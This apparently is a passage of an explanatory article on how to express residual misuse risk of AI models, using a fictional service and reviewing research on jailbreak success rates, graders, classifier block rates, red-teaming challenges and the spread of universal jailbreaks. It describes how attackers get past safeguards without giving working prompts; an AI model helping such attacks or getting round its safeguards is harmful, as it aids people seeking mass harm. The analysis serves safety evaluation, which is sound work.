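# Units of residual misuse risk: per query, per attacker, per model release and per year

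## What a residual risk figure must state

Residual misuse risk is the danger that people will cause serious harm with an AI model even with its developer's safeguards operating. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, ban users who keep making them, and run classifiers (separate programs that read the traffic and block dangerous text). None of these safeguards works every time, and users have found many jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request its safeguards should block.

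People state residual misuse risk in several units, and the same system can look safe in one and alarming in another. A developer may report how often the safeguards fail per query. An analyst may care more about the chance of success for a determined attacker, a person or small group that keeps trying to get past the safeguards to cause large-scale harm. Other figures cover one model release or one year, and a yearly figure may be a probability or an expected number of deaths.

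### One service, six figures

Suppose an AI service answers 1 billion queries a day. One query in a million is a prohibited request, which the safeguards ought to block. That is 1,000 prohibited requests a day, or 365,000 a year, and the safeguards fail on 1 in 1,000 of them. Most people who make these requests are curious or careless and go no further, but each year 20 determined attackers make 500 attempts each. An attacker's first success counts as a bypass, and later successes add no further risk. Each bypass adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 1 million people. The developer replaces each release after six months.

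Every line of this table is then true of the service:

| Unit | Event counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Per query, all traffic | The service gives prohibited help | 1 in a billion |
| Per prohibited request | The service gives prohibited help | 1 in 1,000 |
| Per determined attacker | At least one success in 500 tries | 39% |
| Per release | A catastrophe within six months | about 0.04% |
| Per year | A catastrophe within twelve months | about 0.08% |
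| Expected deaths per year | Deaths, weighted by their probability | about 790 |

The service is fictional and its numbers are not estimates of anything real. Later sections derive each line of the table, but a rough account shows why the lines do not conflict. Both query figures describe the same failures, about one a day, divided by a billion queries in one case and by a thousand prohibited requests in the other. The attacker's 39% is the chance that at least one of 500 tries succeeds when each succeeds 1 time in 1,000. A release is available for half a year, so it carries half the yearly risk. The 790 deaths are the yearly probability multiplied by a million. A developer could quote the top line to reassure the public and a critic could quote the bottom one, even if they agreed on all the facts.

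### The five parts of a risk figure

In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asks which metrics should measure a safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold on each metric corresponds to a given level of risk. Nobody can answer the second question for a residual risk figure with missing parts. A complete figure has five parts: the event it counts, its denominator, its period, the conditions it assumes, and the baseline it is measured against.

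A query can lead to deaths through a series of events: a bad answer, a bypass, an attack and then the deaths themselves. The invented service has 365 bad answers a year, about 8 attackers who achieve a bypass, and a catastrophe roughly once in 1,300 years. The example gives no separate figure for attacks, since the 1 in 10,000 covers both whether the attacker attempts one and whether it works. Even the smallest of these events needs a definition. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structured argument that a hypothetical developer could use to show that its safeguards keep risk low. It grades each answer from 0, no help at all, to 1, as helpful as the same model with no safeguards. It counts a "misuse attempt" only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Someone who types one prohibited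 question and loses interest would therefore appear in a count of bad answers but not in a count of attempts.

An expected number of deaths is an average, so it doesn't show how the deaths are spread across years. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide he wrote for a US National Research Council committee in 1989, pointed out that a technology with a steady annual toll can have the same average as one that is harmless except for a rare disaster. Car travel has a steady toll. The physicist Richard Wilson (1986) told a conference on risk that it killed about 50,000 people each year and that the next year's figure would probably fall between 45,000 and 55,000, so the average was also a forecast. The 790 expected deaths can't be used that way, because the service causes no deaths in more than 99.9% of years and a million in each of the others. Whether the two kinds of risk deserve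 equal weight is a question of values. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, observed that experts tend to equate riskiness with expected annual mortality, while the public also gives weight to factors such as dread and the potential for catastrophe.

The denominator, the number the count is divided by, can change for reasons unrelated to danger. If harmless traffic on the invented service doubled, the top line of the table would improve to 1 in 2 billion. The other five lines would not change, because attackers would face the same safeguards and make the same number of attempts.

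A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period. The 0.04% and the 0.08% describe the same danger over six months and over twelve. The 39% covers however long an attacker takes to make 500 tries. An annual figure from January could also be badly out of date by the summer. The model of Clymer and colleagues produces an annualized risk, but their hypothetical developer keeps re-estimating it for as long as the AI is in use. In one of their simulations, the safeguards suddenly stop working, and the risk takes three months to climb past the developer's threshold because novices need time to carry out an attempt.

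Conditions are the assumptions that must hold for the figure to be right. The example assumes that there are always 20 attackers, that each makes 500 tries, and that every try has the same chance of success, independent of the others. Clymer and colleagues list comparable assumptions for their model, including that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year and that the attempts are independent. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution.

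Independence is probably the most worrying assumption because of universal jailbreaks, which work across most prohibited requests in a domain. If one of the 20 attackers found one and shared it, the others would no longer need 500 tries, and the 39% would rise towards 100% for all of them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event defeats the safeguard for many queries or attackers at once. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a 2026 article in AI Frontiers, reports that researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Narrower jailbreaks can matter too. According to the same article, an alleged jailbreak limited to cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to the model Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. Anthropic, which makes that model,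 has noted that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. A figure that assumes "no universal jailbreak" should therefore state what would count as one.

The baseline is the situation against which the risk is measured. In the example, a bypass adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe to whatever chance the attacker had without the AI. Analysts call this increase uplift. Clymer and colleagues calculate it from three scenarios: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them. Subtracting the risk in the first scenario from the risk in the third gives the harm that the safeguarded assistant contributes. A related quantity, marginal risk, is the risk that one model or developer adds to what would exist without it. It can be small if attackers could turn to a similar model elsewhere.

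Comparing the assistant with and without safeguards instead measures how much the safeguards help. Without them, all 20 attackers would get what they wanted, the yearly probability of catastrophe would be 0.2%, and the expected deaths would be 2,000. With them, the expected deaths are 790. The safeguards therefore stop 99.9% of prohibited requests but prevent only about 60% of the expected deaths, and a developer could honestly advertise either percentage.

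### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Disputes over the unit of risk are much older than AI, and the best-known case in the literature on risk perception comes from coal mining. *The Risk Game*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reports that between 1950 and 1970 coal mines became much less risky in accidental deaths per ton of coal but marginally riskier in accidental deaths per employee. Slovic took the example from Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson's 1982 book *Risk/Benefit Analysis* and used it as evidence that the choice of measure can make a technology look more or less risky.

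US government statistics support his claim. In the table below, the deaths and numbers of miners come from the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, and the tonnage comes from the Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*. The rates are calculated by dividing these figures.

| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
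| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | −70% |
| Coal, million short tons | 560.4 | 612.7 | +9% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

Frank Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, found nearly the same rates in 1989 and explained them. New machinery let the mines keep up production with far fewer people, and hundreds of thousands of miners lost their jobs. Deaths fell, but the workforce shrank faster, so the miners who stayed ran a greater risk than before.

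"Marginally" is too weak a word for a rise of 35%, although the size of the rise depends heavily on which years are compared, because mining deaths varied so much from year to year. If the comparison is moved forward one year, to 1951 and 1971, the rate per thousand miners falls from 1.78 to 1.27. Averaging over several years is fairer and still shows a rise. The rate for 1966 to 1970 was 22% higher than the rate for 1950 to 1954.

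The claim was true of 1950 to 1970, but some retellings dropped the dates and made it false. Fischhoff wrote in 1989 that "today's" mines were marginally riskier per employee than those of 30 years earlier. Wilson himself said in 1986 that the risk per miner had stayed almost constant for 30 years. Neither statement matched the record by then. MSHA's data show 1.72 deaths per thousand miners in 1956 and 0.35 in 1985, a fall of four-fifths. MSHA began to include office workers in 1973, which lowers the later rates a little, but the count of miners did not jump that year.

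Crouch and Wilson thought the right measure of risk depended on who was asking. A country that needs a certain amount of coal will care about deaths per ton, and a labor leader will care about deaths per worker. Wilson later pointed out that a mine could halve the risk per worker by hiring twice as many workers and having each of them work alternate weeks. The risk per ton and the danger of an hour underground would not change.

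The labor statistician Royal Meeker had already proposed a measure that is not open to this trick, which was to count deaths against the hours that workers spent exposed to the hazard. Silverman (1927) quoted him in *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, an article for a union magazine that accused the industry's experts of hiding how deadly American mines were by measuring deaths per ton of coal. Meeker called the tonnage basis "utterly erroneous". By Silverman's figures, coal mines in the decade to 1921 killed 4.26 of every thousand full-time workers a year in America and 1.29 in Britain. Per ton, the two countries would have looked nearly equal, because an American miner dug about three times as much coal in a day.

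Crouch and Wilson advised analysts to present both measures and let the decision-maker choose. This is sensible as far as it goes, but Laird objected that analysts may not think of every measure worth presenting. Laird also objected that calling deaths per ton the "national" view makes it sound like the public interest, and makes the miners' concern about who bears the risk sound like special pleading. Slovic put the point more bluntly: "Defining risk is thus an exercise in power."

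A risk figure per query, averaged over all traffic, improves as an AI service grows, much as mining deaths per ton improved with mechanization, whether or not a determined attacker finds the work any harder. But anyone can convert deaths per ton into deaths per miner with one more number, the tons produced per miner, which can be calculated from government data and rose from about 1,160 in 1950 to about 4,240 in 1970. The corresponding numbers for an AI service are the tries per attacker, the attackers per year and the chance that a bypass ends in catastrophe, and these are much harder to obtain.

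## Measuring the safeguard failure rate per query

The failure rate per query is the easiest of the six figures to measure, because a developer can do it before any attacker reaches the service. An evaluator picks requests that the model should refuse, collects the model's answers, grades each one as harmful or harmless, and divides the number of harmful answers by the total. Researchers usually call the result an attack success rate. Some of the evaluator's choices at each step can change the result by a factor of ten or more, even if the model stays the same.

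### Requests, answers and grades

A request belongs in the test only if a full answer to it would be harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 requests that another team had used to compare jailbreaks and found that many were harmless. One was about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one clearly did. When a test includes harmless requests, it counts a model's appropriate answers as failures.

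Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it in full on another. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many answers to collect for each request and how to count them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model that anyone can download, without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of the answers was harmful. With 100 answers per request, and a request counted as a failure if any answer was harmful, the same model failed on half of the requests according to an AI grader and on 42% according to a rougher check by hand. If all the requests were equally hard, half of them would fail under this rule even with fewer than 1 harmful answer in 100.

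Published comparisons sometimes mix the two ways of counting. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but had allowed its own attack 392 answers per request and the rival only one. In the invented service every answer counts separately, so 1 in 1,000 is the share of answers that are bad, not the share of requests that would eventually get through if someone kept asking.

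The crudest way to grade an answer is to search it for refusal phrases and count it as harmful if it has none. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with an AI grader that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For one family of attacks, tested on three models, the success rate was 96.0% by phrase search and 2.7% by the AI grader. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English. They tested only small models and did not check the AI grader against independent human labels, so the size of the gap may differ for other systems. Still, readers can learn very little from an attack success rate without a description of the grader.

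A more careful method compares each answer with what the same model would say without safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used it to test classifiers that Anthropic had trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They had a language model list the key points in the unguarded answers, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as well against that list as the unguarded answers did. People still found ways to game the test, such as getting the model to write very long answers that gained points through volume. The researchers thought many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

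Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

measured rate = (share of bad answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers misjudged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and the grader catches every bad answer but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is then 0.1% plus almost 1%, or about 1.1%, which is about eleven times the true rate. An evaluator can remove the false alarms by reading every answer the grader flagged. Finding any bad answers the grader missed is much harder, because they are mixed in with thousands of harmless ones.

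### One in a thousand or one in a billion

Once the evaluator has counted the failures, the choice of base remains. Both query figures for the invented service come from the same daily failure:

| Base | Queries a day | Failures a day | Failure rate | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests only | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 365 |
| All traffic | 1 billion | 1 | 1 in a billion | 365 |

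If safeguards fail on one in 1,000 prohibited queries, and one query in a million is prohibited, then the failure rate across all queries is one in a billion (1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000). That rate happens to match a well-known limit that aviation engineers apply per flight hour, but the safeguards still fail on one in 1,000 prohibited queries.

The yearly count is a useful check because it comes out the same whether the developer measures the failure rate over all traffic or over prohibited requests alone. It also makes it easier to notice when someone has paired a rate with the wrong volume. Applying the rate of 1 in 1,000 to all traffic would give a million failures a day, and applying the rate of 1 in a billion to prohibited requests alone would give one failure in about 2,700 years.

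A developer can count total queries from its server logs, but nobody labels the prohibited ones. The developer finds those largely with the same classifiers whose failures it wants to measure, so a jailbreak that fools the classifiers may be missing from the counts of both failures and prohibited requests. Reading a random sample of traffic would avoid this problem but take far too long. A million random queries to the invented service would contain about one prohibited request and have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a failure. Evaluators therefore write or collect prohibited requests for their tests, and the rates they measure apply to those requests, not to all traffic.

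### The bases of published block rates

Anthropic's research on classifiers has measured failure on many different bases. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and then built an improved version that refused far fewer harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less compute.

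| System | Figure | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.5% gave harmful answers | Random sample of 10% of the red-teamers' queries |
| Prototype | About 44% refused | Ordinary traffic on Claude.ai |
| Improved version | Under 5% gave harmful answers | 5,681 machine-generated jailbreak attempts on ten chemical-weapons questions |
| Improved version | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai |
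| Successor | 0.05% refused | Queries in a month of ordinary traffic |
| Successor | 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand | About 198,000 queries from red-teamers |

The improved version's failure rate is ten times the prototype's in the first and third rows because the two rates come from different test sets. When Sharma and colleagues ran the improved method on the red-teamers' queries, it did better than the prototype. The researchers had removed from the machine-generated set any attempt that failed even against a model with no safety training. They did not do this for the red-teamers' queries, and only about 16% of those worked on such a model, probably because people had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. If we count only the queries that could have worked, the prototype's failure rate rises from 0.5% to roughly 3%.

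Without classifiers, both tests produced a figure of 14%, but for the red-teamers' queries it is the share that succeeded, and for the machine-generated queries it is the share the model blocked. The other 86% of the machine-generated queries succeeded.

The refusal rates measure the burden on ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a share of conversations and theirs is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. Most refusals can also be unjustified even when the refusal rate is low. If the invented service refused 0.05% of its traffic, it would refuse 500,000 queries a day. Only 1,000 queries a day are prohibited, so at least 499 of every 500 refused queries would be harmless.

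The last row counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which Cunningham and colleagues recorded when one attack got adequate answers to more than five of eight target questions. An attacker who finds such an attack can reuse it, so 1 discovery in 198,000 queries doesn't mean 1 harmful answer in 198,000.

### What a clean test proves

Evaluators often report that a test found no failures at all. The result sounds conclusive, but its strength depends on the number of tries. If the true failure rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of getting through N of them without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

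(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For large N the solution is close to p = 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. A run of 100 tries without a failure is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a clean run of 3,000 with a rate of up to 1 in 1,000. The invented service, which fails on 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests, would pass a test of 3,000 tries about one time in twenty. An evaluator would need 3 million clean tries to support a claim of 1 in a million.

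In about 198,000 attempts on the successor system, no red-teamer found a jailbreak that answered all eight target questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model. If the attempts were independent, the formula would put the rate of such jailbreaks below 1 in 66,000 attempts. They were not independent, because red-teamers work on an attack for hours, changing a query and trying again. The only serious vulnerability they found in this system took 30 hours. The 198,000 attempts therefore amount to a much smaller number of long campaigns, and the true bound is considerably weaker.

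Even if every attempt were independent, counts this small would vary a lot by chance. Testing of an earlier version of the classifiers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, nearly four times the successor's rate. But if the successor were no better than that version, testers would still find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. These counts alone therefore don't establish that the successor is stronger, though it may well be.

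The formula also assumes that the test requests resemble those that real attackers will send. Cunningham and colleagues report a case where this assumption failed. Red-teamers in their bounty program, which pays for successful attacks, sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the system without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. More queries from the bounty participants might never have revealed these jailbreaks.

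Block rates for a single system can vary widely across test sets. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), one set of classifiers blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, 72.3% of a virology test, 98.3% of successful attacks from an earlier bounty program, 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful questions, and 100% of the material from an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the first two sets, which deliberately exclude the most dangerous questions, so their lower figures do not necessarily show that the classifiers failed. Someone who saw only one of the five figures could conclude that the classifiers miss about a third of harmful requests, or that they miss none.

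If a test set omits even a rare kind of attack, the measured failure rate can be far too low. Suppose that 1% of real attackers' requests took a form the evaluator never thought of, and that half of those succeeded. The true failure rate would be at least 1 in 200, even if the system had passed a million tests of every other kind.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The 3/N bound treats all refusals alike, although some queries come much closer to success than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to that query shows the prohibited behavior. A query that works 1 time in 500 will usually get a refusal in an ordinary test, but an evaluator who samples it thousands of times can tell it apart from a query that never works.

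From the elicitation probabilities p1, p2, …, pn of n queries, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest of p1, …, pn | How often the most effective query works |
| Behavior frequency | Share of queries with p above a threshold τ | How common dependable bad queries are |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn) | The chance of at least one bad answer if each query is sampled once |

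In the invented service, every prohibited request has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. The worst-query risk is also 1 in 1,000, and the behavior frequency is zero for any threshold above that. The aggregate risk over one day's 1,000 prohibited requests is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. In a different service, 1 prohibited request in 1,000 works every time and the rest never do. This service has the same average failure rate and aggregate risk, but its worst-query risk over enough requests is close to 100%. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone who can try repeatedly or reuse a query that works.

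The most dangerous queries may be too rare to turn up in a small test, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate to them. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries that score above some high value s, then

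log S = a × s + b

where a and b are constants and a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. To find the score q(n) that only 1 query in n exceeds, set S equal to 1/n:

log(1/n) = a × q(n) + b

−log n = a × q(n) + b

q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting the score q(n) back into a probability gives exp(−exp(−q(n))), the forecast of worst-query risk among n queries. To forecast behavior frequency, the researchers find the n at which this probability equals the threshold, and the frequency is 1/n. To forecast aggregate risk, they simulate a large set of queries, taking the ordinary ones from the test and the extreme ones from the line.

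The published version of the last formula has log n − b, which is almost certainly a slip, because the derivation gives log n + b. Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. For this distribution, their appendix gives a = −1/β and b = μ/β, where μ is the curve's location and β its spread. With these values, the derived formula correctly becomes μ + β log n, while the published one reverses the sign of μ.

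A made-up example shows how much the sign matters. Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and 1 query in 1,000 has one above 1 in 1,000. A line through those two points predicts that the best query in 10,000 will work about 1 time in 180, and the best in 100,000 about 1 time in 49. With the published sign, the prediction would be that the best query in 10,000 works 98% of the time. The error is probably only in the paper's text and not in its calculations, because forecasts that bad would have been hard to miss.

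Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the target model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling and grading thousands of answers. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those of a baseline that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

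The new method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value.

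Across the wider set of worst-query forecasts, 72% came within one order of magnitude. Since the average error was a factor of 50, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually about right but occasionally very wrong, and a developer would not know in advance which kind of forecast it had.

The method's forecasts of behavior frequency had an average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.7 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, the errors were 1.3 and 2.5. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and checked each one for a key term, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. The average error for worst-query risk in that experiment was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts also predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query had worked more than half the time but a later query did.

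All of these results depend on attackers not adapting. The same language model wrote the test queries and the later ones from the same instructions, and it did not adapt the later ones to earlier failures. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust to the model and say they did not study this. A universal jailbreak would probably be the worst case, because a new kind of query may fall far from a line fitted to old ones. The forecasts are also based on only ten queries, so an unlucky test set can make them inaccurate.

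The jump in scale from a test to a year of use is more manageable if the developer counts prohibited requests rather than all queries. The experiments covered increases of up to about three orders of magnitude. Going from a test of 1,000 prohibited requests to the 365,000 that the invented service receives in a year is within that range, but going from 1,000 random queries to the year's total traffic of 365 billion is far outside it.

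### Weighting answers by what people can do with them

A failure rate gives the same weight to every answer that the grader counts as harmful, even though some instructions are easy to follow and others require a laboratory and years of training. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose a metric that allows for this:

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries it out, given the answer

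They estimate the probability that someone will act on the answer from the expertise, equipment, time and other resources needed, and assume that people are less likely to act when they need more. A language model scored the severity of each request and the resources needed on short numerical scales, and people checked the resource scores.

Chen and colleagues then compared four standard sets of test requests with harmful requests from two large collections of real conversations. On average, the test requests cost about 1.5 times as much to carry out as the real ones. Models also tended to refuse costly requests more reliably than cheap ones. For one of OpenAI's open-weight models, requests of medium severity succeeded 34% of the time when they were cheapest to carry out and never when they were most expensive. A test set full of costly requests could therefore understate the failure rate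 for the requests people usually make.

This is a fair criticism of the test sets, but it matters less for catastrophic risk, where the main concern is the few people who would go to great expense. The metric also can't give an expected number of deaths, because its scores only rank answers by severity, and a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. The example of the invented service instead estimates harm with a probability, the 1 in 10,000 chance that a bypass leads to a catastrophe.

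Other researchers have combined severity and likelihood in different ways. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers had an AI grader use both to sort unsafe answers into four levels, from negligible to high. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, calls the average severity of a model's answers "expected harm" and counts refusals as zero. This average falls whenever the model refuses more test queries, even if the answers it still gives are just as easy to act on.

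## Converting a per-query rate into risk per determined attacker

The hypothetical service blocks 999 of every 1,000 prohibited requests, yet 39% of its determined attackers get through within 500 tries. A one-line formula converts the first figure into the second, but it relies on assumptions about how attackers use their tries. Other plausible assumptions give answers from almost zero to almost 100%.

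### The formula for repeated tries

As in a test that finds no failures, the chance that n independent tries all come to nothing is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the invented service, p is 0.001 and n is 500:

1 − 0.999^500 = 1 − 0.606 = 0.394, or about 39%

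Other failure rates and numbers of tries give these chances:

| Tries | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

Reducing a safeguard's failure rate tenfold can reduce the risk per attacker by much less. For an attacker with 500 tries, reducing the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the chance of success only from 99.3% to 39%. The next tenfold reduction lowers it to 4.9%. To keep this attacker's chance of success to 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 50,000.

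Multiplying p by n is a common shortcut that works when the product is small. In the example it gives 0.5, which is the average number of successes per attacker. The chance of at least one success is lower because some attackers succeed more than once. With 3,000 tries, the shortcut gives 300%, which is impossible as a probability.

Here p must be the rate for prohibited requests. If p were the rate for all traffic, the formula would give an attacker with 500 tries only a 1 in 2 million chance of success.

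### Uneven questions and uneven attackers

The formula uses the same p for every try, but some queries have a much higher elicitation probability (the chance of working on any one attempt) than others. Suppose the safeguards fail 10% of the time on 1% of prohibited questions and never fail on the rest. The average failure rate is still 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. An attacker's chance of success now depends on how he or she uses the 500 tries:

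| Use of the 500 tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Repeats one question picked at random | 1% |
| Asks 50 random questions ten times each | 28% |
| Asks a new random question every time | 39% |
| Repeats a question already known to be weak | almost 100% |

An attacker who repeats one random question has a 99% chance of having picked one that will never work. Trying 50 questions ten times each raises the chance of at least one success to 28%, since each question has a 0.01 × (1 − 0.9^10) = 0.65% chance of being weak and succeeding within ten tries. An attacker who changes the question every time faces the average rate on each try, so the formula holds exactly. An attacker who already knows a weak question needs only ten tries on average.

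The average rate therefore overstates an attacker's chance of success if they keep repeating one question, but understates it if they learn which questions work, as determined attackers probably do.

Changing the question helps an attacker only if any answer will do. Someone planning a particular attack needs particular answers, and developers guard some subjects much better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies described a model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

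Attackers differ as much as questions do. In a public challenge that Anthropic described in 2025, red-teamers tried to get a model protected by an early version of its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight.

Differences in skill change the result even when the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose that one of the invented service's 20 attackers succeeds on 1 try in 50 and the other 19 never succeed. The average over all their tries is still 1 in 1,000, but only the skilled attacker is likely to get through, and is almost certain to, so the service has one bypass a year instead of about eight.

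### Thirty answers instead of one

The main example counts an attacker's first success as a bypass, but one answer may not be enough to cause a catastrophe. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a non-expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

Suppose the attacker needs 30 useful answers, and that each try still succeeds 1 time in 1,000, independently of the rest. The chance of exactly k successes in n tries is

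C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tries succeed. Adding up these chances for 500 tries gives 9% for at least two successes, 0.02% for at least five, and about 1 in 6 billion for at least ten. For at least 30, the chance is around 1 in 10^42, which is impossible for practical purposes. Collecting 30 answers would take 30,000 tries on average, or 60 years at 500 tries a year.

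A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because finding one gives the attacker all 30 answers. The risk then depends on u, the chance that the attacker obtains a universal jailbreak during the project. Nobody can calculate u from p, because a service may give occasional bad answers for years without having a universal jailbreak, and a service with an excellent block rate may have one that no tester has found.

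An attacker can find a universal jailbreak, buy one, or copy one that somebody has made public. If these routes are independent, and leaving aside other companies' models,

u = 1 − (1 − chance of finding) × (1 − chance of buying) × (1 − chance of copying)

With made-up chances of 5%, 2% and 34%, u is 39%. This happens to match the figure in the main example, but here most of the risk comes from copying. The main example's 39% is right if the attacker needs only one answer, or if the first success is a universal jailbreak. It is far too high if the attacker has to succeed 30 separate times.

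Real jailbreaks seem to fall between these extremes. In Anthropic's challenge, red-teamers who already had seven answers needed at least three hours of active work to get the eighth. At three hours per answer, going from eight answers to 30 would take another 66 hours. The sixth answer took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader, and a real attacker would have no grader to confirm that an answer was right.

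The answers that red-teamers obtained were also less complete. Averaged over the eight questions, answers that passed contained about 70% as many of the expected details as an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic wrote that the unguarded model scored "consistently much higher", but in its own results the jailbroken answers scored slightly better on one question. The company acknowledged that the gap probably arose largely because red-teamers moved on as soon as an answer passed. Someone with a real use for the information might have kept going.

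### One discovery and many attackers

The 39% applies to attackers who work alone. If all 20 do, about eight get through in an average year, and all 20 would get through in the same year less than once every 100 million years.

Sharing changes this even if universal jailbreaks are hard to find. Suppose each of the 20 attackers has a 1% chance of finding one in a given year. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, the service has an average of 0.2 bypasses a year. If they share them, all 20 get through in any year when at least one of them succeeds. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, so the average rises to 3.6 bypasses a year. This kind of common-cause failure is hard to anticipate because the service would have no bypasses in about four years out of five.

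Most people who look for jailbreaks don't want to hurt anyone, but Clymer and colleagues point out that they may still find and share methods that attackers can use. If 1,000 hobbyists each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a year and posting it online, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so. The risk from a given attacker can therefore rise without any change in that attacker's skill or effort.

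Proposals for grading jailbreaks have begun to take this into account. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government assess a jailbreak's "diffusion", or how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The scale runs from a jailbreak limited to a single sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can copy. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks has a similar measure called discoverability. A public technique gets the top score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

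Attackers who share a jailbreak also risk losing it, because developers watch the places where people share them. Anthropic pays outside firms to monitor forums and black markets, and pays rewards to people who report universal jailbreaks. The company therefore considers black-market purchases an unlikely route, since a seller would have to find customers who would use the jailbreak and never claim the reward.

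### Measuring effort in hours, money and bans

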